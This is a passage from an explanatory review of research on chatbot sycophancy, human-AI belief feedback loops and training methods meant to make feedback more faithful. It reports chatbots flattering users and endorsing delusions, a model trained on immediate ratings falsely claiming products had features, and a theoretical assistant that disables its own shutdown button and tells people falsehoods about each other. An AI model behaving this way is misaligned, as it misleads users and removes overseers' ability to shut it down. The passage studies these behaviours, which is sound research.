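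The remaining risk is small for an ideal reasoner. If she starts out undecided and her beliefs about how the chatbot might behave are correct, probability theory implies she becomes 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. This is an average over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, so the risk can be higher at some of them. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny percentage of a billion chatbot users is a lot of people. Real people also don't have this guarantee, because they don't know how a chatbot chooses its replies. But they could ask someone else, such as a doctor, whereas the simulated user has no other source of information.

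This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people's choices moved closer together after a chat, which concerned group averages.

There is some evidence that users and chatbots influence each other in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, including members of a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. A language model labelled the messages that endorsed delusions. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the timing of these messages significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user.

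Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker and lasted longer. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This would make sense if the model was continuing the text of the conversation so far, and it suggests that starting a new chat could sometimes interrupt a spiral, if the chatbot's memory does not carry the delusion over. But the analysis relies on the order of messages, which cannot prove that one caused another. The sample also includes only people for whom something had apparently gone wrong, so it can't show how often this happens.

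### The lock-in hypothesis

If everyone consults the same AI and the AI learns from everyone, a mistake could in theory become established across a whole population. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define "lock-in" as a state in which some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They predict that feedback between people and AI will eventually lock in false beliefs, which will then be hard to correct with new evidence.

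In their mathematical model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, each time with some random error. They report their estimates to an AI, along with how sure they are. The AI combines the reports and sends everyone the result, which they combine with their own measurements. They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence even though it already includes their earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice. This makes them too confident, and they report that confidence back to the AI.

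Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much the two sides trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. With N − 1 people and one AI, lock-in occurs if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, each trip through the AI multiplies the weight of old evidence by 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. The old evidence soon outweighs the new, and the group becomes certain of an estimate that depends mostly on its earliest measurements. With both weights at 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25, so recirculated evidence loses influence and the group gradually finds the true value.

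With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues note that a huge population doesn't automatically meet the condition, since people may give less weight to each opinion as the group grows. They also acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems gain independently of people could work against lock-in.

The theorem proves that the group will not settle on exactly the right value, but not how far off it will be. If 100 people make independent errors, the average of their first measurements will typically be off by only a tenth of one person's typical error, and settling on that average might do little harm. The danger is greater if their errors tend to be in the same direction, as they were in the face experiment, because averaging does not remove a shared bias.

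Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 AI agents that held opinions on four topics, including population decline. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", another AI that summarised all their opinions. On every topic, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme.

This is weak evidence about people, because AI agents are poor stand-ins for them. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 people who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their positions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and took neutral positions too often. AI agents may also follow a crowd more readily. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) had agents recommend songs after seeing how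 many recommendations each song already had. In most of the 13 models tested, these counts swayed agents more than download counts had swayed people in an older experiment, although the tasks differed. More capable models were less susceptible, but the lock-in simulation used a small one, GPT-4.1 Nano.

### Did new versions of GPT narrow what people wrote?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave 167,062 people access to OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then measured how far apart on the tree the concepts in users' messages tended to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

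If AI use narrows people's thinking, the diversity of their messages should fall over time. It fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

The researchers also checked whether the trend bent suddenly on the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which OpenAI had presumably trained on more recent human data. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should not produce a bend on exactly those dates. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study.

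To check whether the site had merely attracted different users, the researchers compared the messages each of the most active 1% of users wrote before and after the switches. All six measures of diversity pointed to a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance.

Even if new versions did narrow what people wrote about, a feedback loop might not be the cause. A new version could be better at some tasks, and people might use it mainly for those. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that the new version had absorbed users' beliefs and passed them back. The measure also tracks which concepts appear in messages, not what people believe about them. Users might all write about immigration and still disagree about it as much as before. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and say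 they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

### Groups that mix people and AI

Experiments with mixed groups of people and AI have produced more encouraging results. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged participants in a five-by-five grid. Everyone started with the same short story about a man called John who can't find his key. At each step, a new participant at each position chose a neighbouring story and elaborated on it. One grid contained only people, one only GPT-4o, and one an equal mix of the two. In total, 879 people took part.

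Over 25 steps, the AI-only stories became slightly more alike, while those in the mixed grid became more varied and ended up the most diverse. People tended to keep John, the key and the cat. GPT-4o dropped them and added new material, but it kept returning to the same themes, such as space and dreams. In the mixed grid, these tendencies partly offset each other.

*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a larger experiment with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, also found the greatest diversity in networks that mixed the two. People in these networks wrote more varied stories than people who saw only each other's work. Combining different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, brought some of the same benefit.

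But these participants were writing fiction and had been told to add their own ideas. Someone who reads a strange story about John can write a stranger one without giving up a belief or admitting a mistake.

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a similar grid to study a factual question, whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The grid started with a nearly even mix of statements for and against. Over eight rounds, participants picked the neighbouring statement they thought the group would most likely agree with, and reworded it to suit the group. The AI participants were all copies of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

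The researchers coded each statement as 1 (yes), 0 (neutral or balanced) or −1 (no) and measured polarisation by the variance of these values. The variance started close to 1 in every grid.

| Grid | Final polarisation | Final correlation with neighbours' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only (average of 21 runs) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half Grok | 0.20 | 0.61 |

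The mixed grid was the least polarised, but the researchers ran it and the human grid only once each. The average for the Grok-only grids had a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.49, so two runs could easily differ by chance. The instructions also favoured consensus. When the researchers asked Grok for its own opinion instead, the Grok-only grids ended with a polarisation of 0.57.

Low polarisation is not necessarily good either. In the mixed grid, every statement that answered "no" disappeared. This may be progress if those statements were wrong, but measured polarisation would have fallen just as far if the group had abandoned a correct minority view. Because the story experiments counted variety as a success and this one counted agreement, their results cannot simply be combined as evidence against lock-in.

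The mixed groups were also structured differently from the population in the lock-in model. In that model, people never talk to each other, and everyone hears from one AI that learns from them all. In the grids, participants saw statements from several neighbours, and the AI models did not learn from the experiment. The woman's situation is somewhere in between, because she may use the same chatbot as millions of others, but she also has an aunt, colleagues and a brother who can tell her something it hasn't.

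## What do records of real use show?

In an experiment, researchers decide who gets a flattering chatbot and what those people discuss with it. This lets researchers measure the effects of flattery, but not how often people encounter it or who those people are. That requires examining ordinary conversations.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that consumer users had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. The research team, partly at Anthropic, is different from the one that built FeedbackGPT.

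### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. It looks for conversations that could push someone in one of these directions:

- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot could leave the person with false beliefs. It might confirm the woman's suspicion that her brother avoids the hospital out of spite.
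- Value judgement distortion potential: the person lets the chatbot decide what is right or who is at fault. The woman might ask whether she was wrong to shout and adopt the answer as her own.
- Action distortion potential: the person hands over actions that depend on their values. The woman might have the chatbot write a message breaking off contact, and send it unchanged.

"Potential" means that the conversation creates an opening for harm, whether or not harm follows. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, though a good doctor doesn't. The researchers measured potential because a person's values are seldom clear from a transcript.

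The rating for beliefs depends mostly on what the chatbot writes. The other two ratings depend heavily on how much the person delegates to the chatbot, so even advice that suited the woman perfectly could get a high rating if she asked for it often enough.

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own account of the study:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
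| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The most common pattern in the table is "mild" for actions, in which people ask for input on a minor decision but keep the final say. The rarest is "severe" for actions, in which they hand over many decisions in different parts of life.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs if its rate matched Claude's. However, they expect rates to vary a lot between companies.

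### How an AI model labelled the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as plain coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. It also summarised the relevant behaviour, and the researchers worked from descriptions of groups of similar summaries.

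To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons. Each got seven labels, three for the kinds of potential and four for the user's circumstances. Opus gave the same label as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second measure is lenient, because on a four-level scale someone who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Only one person did the labelling, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

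The rarest labels are the least certain. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in a hundred as "severe", it would produce roughly that many false labels, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out such a small error rate. Opus did make some mistakes, such as applying a label meant for users who treat the chatbot as a superior to users who had made Claude call *them* "Master" as well.

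The first step could make the rates too low, because in a separate test it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full procedure would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. Outsiders can't easily check them, because the conversations are private. In a 2026 pilot, however, Anthropic ran analyses for researchers at Stanford and Oxford on about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each, at its own expense and after its legal and privacy teams had reviewed the plans.

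### Who is affected

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, the largest topic with about 40% of conversations. The overall rates are therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who uses a chatbot mainly to talk about family.

The rates also rose with four circumstances that the study calls amplifying factors. The most common was vulnerability, such as a personal crisis or isolation, which was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. The others were emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. The same model rated the circumstances and the potential from the same text, so an emotional conversation may have scored high on both partly because of its tone.

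When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it was usually by agreeing too readily and seldom by inventing facts. These beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. The conversations tended to escalate as the user built on each confirmation. People who asked for moral verdicts mostly kept asking about the same situation, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Users rarely objected and had usually asked for this kind of answer, so Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough.

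Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A release alone would not explain a rise that continued over several months, and Anthropic says its models have become less sycophantic with each generation.

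The mix of rated conversations also changed. As Claude got better at coding, fewer people may have complained about broken code, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the total. This shift can't fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within the high-risk topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating it.

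### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose the woman tells Claude that her brother is selfish, Claude agrees, and she writes that she is done with him. She might have decided this before the conversation, or she might change her mind the next morning. Knowing what Claude contributed requires knowing what she would have believed and done without it, which the transcript doesn't record.

The researchers looked for signs that potential had turned into harm, which they call actualised disempowerment. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for example when a user thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy and then acted on it. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. In these cases, people typically sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it or that it hadn't sounded like them. They found no signs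 of distorted value judgements.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a minimum, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. The figures could also overstate Claude's influence, because some people who believed in a conspiracy may have believed in it already. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it would miss a habit that developed over months.

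Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges the same gap. Transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. In the study, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive advice.

### People who notice the flattery

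Some users recognise sycophancy and discuss it with each other. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit community about ChatGPT.

The easiest sign of sycophancy to spot was stock praise at the start of a reply. Some users tested the chatbot, for example by pitching a business idea they knew was bad. Others put the same question to another chatbot, or asked it again with a different slant to see whether the answer changed. Praise for a plan the user knows is bad is good evidence of sycophancy. The other tests are weaker, because an unreliable chatbot can contradict itself without being sycophantic, and another chatbot's harsher answer isn't necessarily right.

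Once they noticed it, many users wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them. One recommended asking neutral questions, such as what the benefits and drawbacks of bananas are, instead of announcing a suspected allergy. Others skipped the compliments, switched to another chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The study did not test whether any of this worked, but instructions can help. When Naveed and Fain told a model to put accuracy first, its rate of agreement with users' stated views on one test fell from 72% to 55%.

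Noticing the flattery could itself be painful. One user gained confidence in a project from ChatGPT's praise, then gave it up after learning how readily the chatbot praised everything.

Other users valued the affirmation, including people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or loneliness. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement, though such acceptance doesn't require agreeing with the client's account of events.

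Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the Reddit discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% was negative. These figures are not a reliable measure of opinion because they come from counting words, and the search terms included "conversation", "letter" and "press". A larger problem is that people chose to post, and anyone who took the flattery for an honest opinion had nothing to report. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more technically minded than the public. The posts show that some people can detect sycophancy, but they don't show that most people do.

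*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite selection problem. It covers 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, apparently the same group as in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, and reports markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Journalists had confirmed the events described in some participants' logs, so the study has better evidence of harm than the Claude data. But the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of unharmed users, so the 80% figure doesn't show whether these participants received more sycophantic messages than other users.

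### Would approval ratings catch it?

How common sycophancy appears depends on which conversations researchers count. Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which used a sample from March and April 2026, found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Requests for personal guidance made up only about 6% of all conversations, so sycophantic guidance occurred in roughly one conversation in 190. Claude was also about twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back, which they did most often when discussing relationships. Experiments that test chatbots on quarrels therefore cover an uncommon use in which sycophancy is especially frequent.

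A company that relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might not notice. Sharma and colleagues found that rated conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds. The pattern was consistent across topics, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because people rate chats about relationships more kindly than chats about broken code.

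Timing may explain some of the difference. The overall share of thumbs-ups rose from 76% to 84% over the period, while conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common, so more of those conversations came from months when ratings were higher overall. The researchers describe checking the difference by topic but not by month. Unlike Cheng and colleagues in their experiments, they also had no comparison group that received less agreeable replies, so a thumbs-up doesn't show that users would have liked a more independent answer less.

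Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that someone had acted against their values. This is partly by definition, since the main sign was expressed regret. When people had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. So ratings can flag a harm that the user has recognised and come back to report. If the woman gives a draft a thumbs-up that evening and her brother stops speaking to her a week later, her rating will probably remain unchanged.

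Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited the chatbot to confirm a claim or take over a decision, and kept the 360 that most reliably led a model to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 replies to each, and the reward model selected among them. The selected replies supported disempowerment about as often as replies picked at random, so the reward model neither reproduced nor corrected the apparent preference for such replies in users' ratings.

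In one example, a user with a report due had not eaten by early afternoon and asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". Two replies both recommended eating first and then writing the report, but one gave orders and the other left the decision to the user. The reward model scored the reply that gave orders about one point higher, which in the Bradley-Terry model would mean that 73% of raters prefer it. The study counts this as support for disempowerment, but a hungry person gives up very little by letting a chatbot decide whether to eat or work first. A thumbs-up would look the same if the user had asked the chatbot to decide whether to end a marriage.

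## Which training methods make feedback more faithful?

In the Claude study, ratings fell when users came back to say they regretted something they had done. But users give most ratings before they have anything to regret, so asking for ratings later is one way to make feedback to the AI more faithful. Other training methods change how a model weighs what people tell it, or don't use people's approval at all.

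### Judging advice after the consequences

A rating given right after advice is partly a prediction of how the advice will turn out. If a chatbot tells a woman that the hospital will collect her father, her thumbs-up reflects the ride she expects. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations, whether or not the hospital sends a car.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which delays the evaluator's rating of a chatbot. After a user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a second model simulates what happens next. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the chatbot, so they can identify bad advice without anyone having to suffer its consequences.

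Suppose the hospital has no transport service. The chatbot can promise one anyway, or admit that there is none and suggest a taxi. If asked immediately, the woman would rate the promise 5 and the honest answer 3. If asked after no car comes, she would rate the promise 1 and the honest answer still 3, so the honest answer would get the higher rating.

The simulator may be wrong. If it makes a hospital car appear 20% of the time, the promise averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, which is still less than 3. A more persuasive promise can't raise the 20%, provided that developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to distort the facts.

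The argument covers persuasion, but a chatbot can also learn the simulator's mistakes. If a car appeared in more than half of the simulations, the promise would average more than 3 and training would favour it. This could easily happen when the chatbot and the simulator have learned the same misconception from the same data.

The researchers tested the method on chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and people choosing a course. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the shopper could see only some of this information and needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Buying a product without the feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,750 when the cheapest was $1,400 scored 0.8.

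During training, a language model played the shoppers and the evaluator. A small Llama 2 chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' decisions averaged −0.71. It learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With delayed ratings, the average rating was 0.41 and the decisions averaged 0.18. When the chatbot's own model served as the simulator, the decisions still averaged 0.12.

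Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a Llama 3 chatbot trained in one of the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference. But the test covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants chose from a few set questions and read answers the researchers had generated in advance. The 200 participants were therefore judging a small number of distinct pieces of advice.

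The outcome in this task is also unusually easy to simulate, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't lower their rating of a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

For advice with slower effects, the simulation has to run for longer. Liang and colleagues prove that whatever happens after step N can change the total value by at most

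γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest value of a step − lowest value) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the whole future is worth at most 10. After 10 simulated steps, the unseen part could still be worth about 3.1, and after 30 steps about 0.4. A quarrel between siblings may take years to play out, and a simulator would have to invent the brother's reactions from his sister's description of him. If that description is unfair, the evaluator will see an unfair brother in the outcome too.

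### Counting copies as evidence

A chatbot also has to weigh reports that people bring back to it. Suppose the woman says her brother missed an appointment. The chatbot stores this and later repeats it in a summary. She forwards the summary to her aunt, who replies that he shouldn't have missed it, and the woman pastes the reply into the chat. The chatbot now has three reports of the missed appointment, all of which come from her.

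If she is right about such things 80% of the time, and he was otherwise equally likely to have gone or not, her report gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, that he missed it. Treating the three reports as independent gives 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which raises confidence from 80% to more than 98%. That would be correct for three separate witnesses, but these are copies of one report, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. The same double counting caused the lock-in in the model where people and an AI passed their own estimates back to each other.

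Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to avoid it. In one problem, the question is whether a valve is open, and the starting probability is 65%. Ava, who has made eight correct measurements and two incorrect ones, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and records the same result without measuring anything.

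Under the researchers' model, Ava's record implies a reliability of 75%, so her report multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability to 85%. Cleo's report should not change that probability. Mistaking it for another measurement of the same quality would raise the probability to 94%. A second measurement by Ava would multiply the odds by 2.5 instead of 3, because both of her measurements are suspect if she is less reliable than her record suggests.

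Ordinary training would show a model many such problems with the correct probabilities. Huang and colleagues also wrote matched versions of each problem and penalised the model when its answers to them did not fit together:

- Reports that only repeat existing evidence must leave the answer unchanged.
- A new measurement must shift the answer by the correct amount, however many repetitions came before it.
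- The order of two new measurements must make no difference.

They measured the results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

| | Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | Qwen3-4B, with constraints | Phi-4-mini, ordinary training | Phi-4-mini, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error when updating on new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Drift after eight repetitions | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

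The constraints cut the error by 41% to 44% and the drift by 89% to 91%. An upward drift of 1.01 would raise 80% confidence to about 92%, while a drift of 0.09 would raise it to 81%.

A model could also avoid drift by ignoring every report. To rule this out, the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and result, one relaying an old measurement and the other describing a new one. On a scale from 0 (the model treated both reports alike) to 1 (it distinguished them correctly), the models scored 0.03 and 0.07 with ordinary training, and 0.78 and 0.77 with the constraints. In a single run with Qwen, a version trained to disregard repetitions but without the other two constraints drifted as little as the full method, but its error on new evidence was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.41.

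The researchers also simulated a feedback loop in which more users repeat a model's claim back to it when the model is more confident. If the model's confidence is 90% and the simulated users' trust in it is 0.8, two users repeat the claim. If its confidence is 60%, only one does. After three rounds, the constraints had reduced average drift by 71% for Qwen and 91% for Phi, compared with ordinary training. But the simulated users followed a formula that converts trust into repetition, and real people may repeat a chatbot's claims for different reasons.

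Some of the improvement may come from more varied training data, since the constrained models trained on 13 versions of each problem and the others on seven. When the starting probabilities and track records differed from those in training, the constraints reduced the error by only 11% and 14%, and the individual probabilities became slightly less accurate.

The biggest gap between this benchmark and a real conversation is that every report in the benchmark came with its correct source. Nobody has told the woman's chatbot that the aunt is repeating her. The chatbot counts the same evidence twice if it treats the aunt as a witness, but if she was actually at the hospital and it assumes she is only repeating the woman, it discards evidence. Huang and colleagues describe both errors but have not measured how much damage they would do.

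### Resisting pressure without ignoring corrections

Most sycophancy tests count how often a model gives up a right answer when a user objects, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two behaviours separately. If a model's first answer was right, they named a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. If the first answer was wrong, they gave it a note with evidence for the right one. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

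One study tested four small open models on common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to verify and mathematics. Without extra training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 71% of its right answers on average and corrected 61% of its wrong ones, while Qwen3 8B gave up 17% and corrected 54%. All four models corrected themselves 7 to 15 percentage points less often when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion.

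The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On claim-verification tasks, this reduced Llama 3.1's yielding by 32.9 points. But the model also accepted valid corrections far less often, which measuring only yielding would have missed. Acceptance fell by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when it came as the user's opinion.

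This was among the worst results. The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those the model got worse at accepting at least one kind of correction, sometimes by only a point or two. With Llama 3.1 on obscure facts, both behaviours improved. Qwen3, which had seldom yielded before training, yielded more often afterwards on all four question sets.

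Training on both kinds of example at once worked better, but in seven of the 16 combinations the two behaviours still did not improve together. Ma and colleagues found a possible reason. Of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding on misconception questions, 32 to 45 were also among the 50 most involved in accepting corrections. The average changes in the models' internal activity for the two behaviours also pointed in similar directions, so pushing against one tended to push against the other.

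The overlap may be partly an artefact. The researchers compared each kind of feedback with no feedback, so some of the shared activity could reflect only that a second message had arrived. When they removed the shared part of the two directions and tried to steer the models with the rest, the number of settings that improved corrections without increasing yielding rose from five of the 36 to ten.

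A fuller test of whether a model defers to people or to evidence would need at least four cases:

| First answer | User's reply | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Objects without a reason | Keep the answer |
| Wrong | Gives sound evidence | Change the answer |
| Right | Gives false or irrelevant evidence | Examine it and keep the answer |
| Wrong | Objects without a reason | Check again, and change the answer only if the check finds a mistake |

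Ma and colleagues' definitions cover the first two cases. Their evidence always supported the right answer, so a model that believed any official-looking note would have done well on corrections. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models that learn from written critiques can come to follow them even when the critiques are wrong, which is the opposite failure and one the third case would detect.

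A penalty that applies only to agreement with false claims, like the proposed correction to RLHF, should do less harm to valid corrections, but it would be hard to apply to the quarrel. If the woman writes "no, he really is selfish", she adds pressure but no evidence. Telling the chatbot that he promised to drive on Tuesday and never came would add evidence, though the chatbot can't check it. The chatbot could reasonably revise its view of what happened on Tuesday without agreeing that her brother is selfish.

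### Rewarding what people can do

Developers could also reward an assistant for increasing what people can do, instead of asking them whether they approve. Researchers call this ability empowerment, and often measure it by how much a person's actions determine what happens next. The woman has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of empowerment if her four options lead to four different results, and none if they all lead to the same result.

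*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. When the next few words are obvious, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant should supply them and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

A language model helps find that point by estimating how likely each next word is. Suppose the estimates are 99%, 98%, 95% and 60%. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole stretch, which is 99% after one word, 97% after two, 92% after three and 55% after four. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. The method needs only examples of finished text, so the assistant has no ratings to raise through flattery.

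In a double-blind study, 18 people each tried two assistants on a programming problem. One had this training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

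These results concern what people liked and kept. The evidence that the method leads to better programs comes from simulations in which another language model played the programmer. That model also produced the training examples. In the study with people, the researchers used a much looser threshold of about 6%, so the assistant went well beyond the obvious.

Ellis and colleagues describe predictability as a rough stand-in for empowerment and have tested it only on competition-style programming problems. In other kinds of writing, a predictable phrase can be the most important one. If the woman starts a message to her brother with "About last night, I'm", a language model may predict "sorry" as the obvious next word, when she still has to decide whether to apologise. The method would also tend to work best for people with conventional intentions, since it fills in what most people would write.

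### Ability to act and sovereignty

Someone can become more able to act and still lose authority over her own decisions. Part of the problem is measuring ability by the number of options, because having more options doesn't always help. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure that also counts how reliably a person gets what she wants. They square her chance of reaching each possible goal, add the squares and take the base-2 logarithm.

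Suppose she wants one option on a menu and is seven times as likely to pick it as any other single option:

| Options on the menu | Chance that she gets what she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.61 bits |
| 6 | 58% | 1.03 bits |
| 20 | 27% | 0.54 bits |

An assistant that maximised this measure would offer her about six options, while one that followed the simpler measure would keep adding more. If she gives the wrong order 10% of the time and is in no great hurry, the first assistant would also ask her to confirm once before acting.

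But the same objective could put an assistant in conflict with its user. In a simple model, Heitzig and Potham show that the assistant would usually let a person pause it but disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently deprive her of its help. She might well be able to do more with the assistant, but if she can't get rid of it, she doesn't have final authority over its role in her life.

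Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a system might give people false beliefs about each other when this helps those people reach their goals. It could tell the woman that her brother is sorry and tell him that she is, and both might then find it easier to make up. By this measure they would have gained power, but each would have made a decision based on a lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for creating false expectations, though they leave open whether the behaviour is undesirable. These predictions are all theoretical, and nobody has yet tested the objective with people.

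Helping one person can take power from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander moving around a small grid with walls and boxes. When the assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted randomly in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. When the assistant instead inferred the user's goal and pursued it, the range was 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander and did so when the bystander got near the user.

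These percentages come from toy grids, so they can't show how often real assistants harm bystanders, but the mechanism is plausible. If the woman's assistant got the hospital to send all messages about her father to her alone, she would have more control over his care and her brother would have less.

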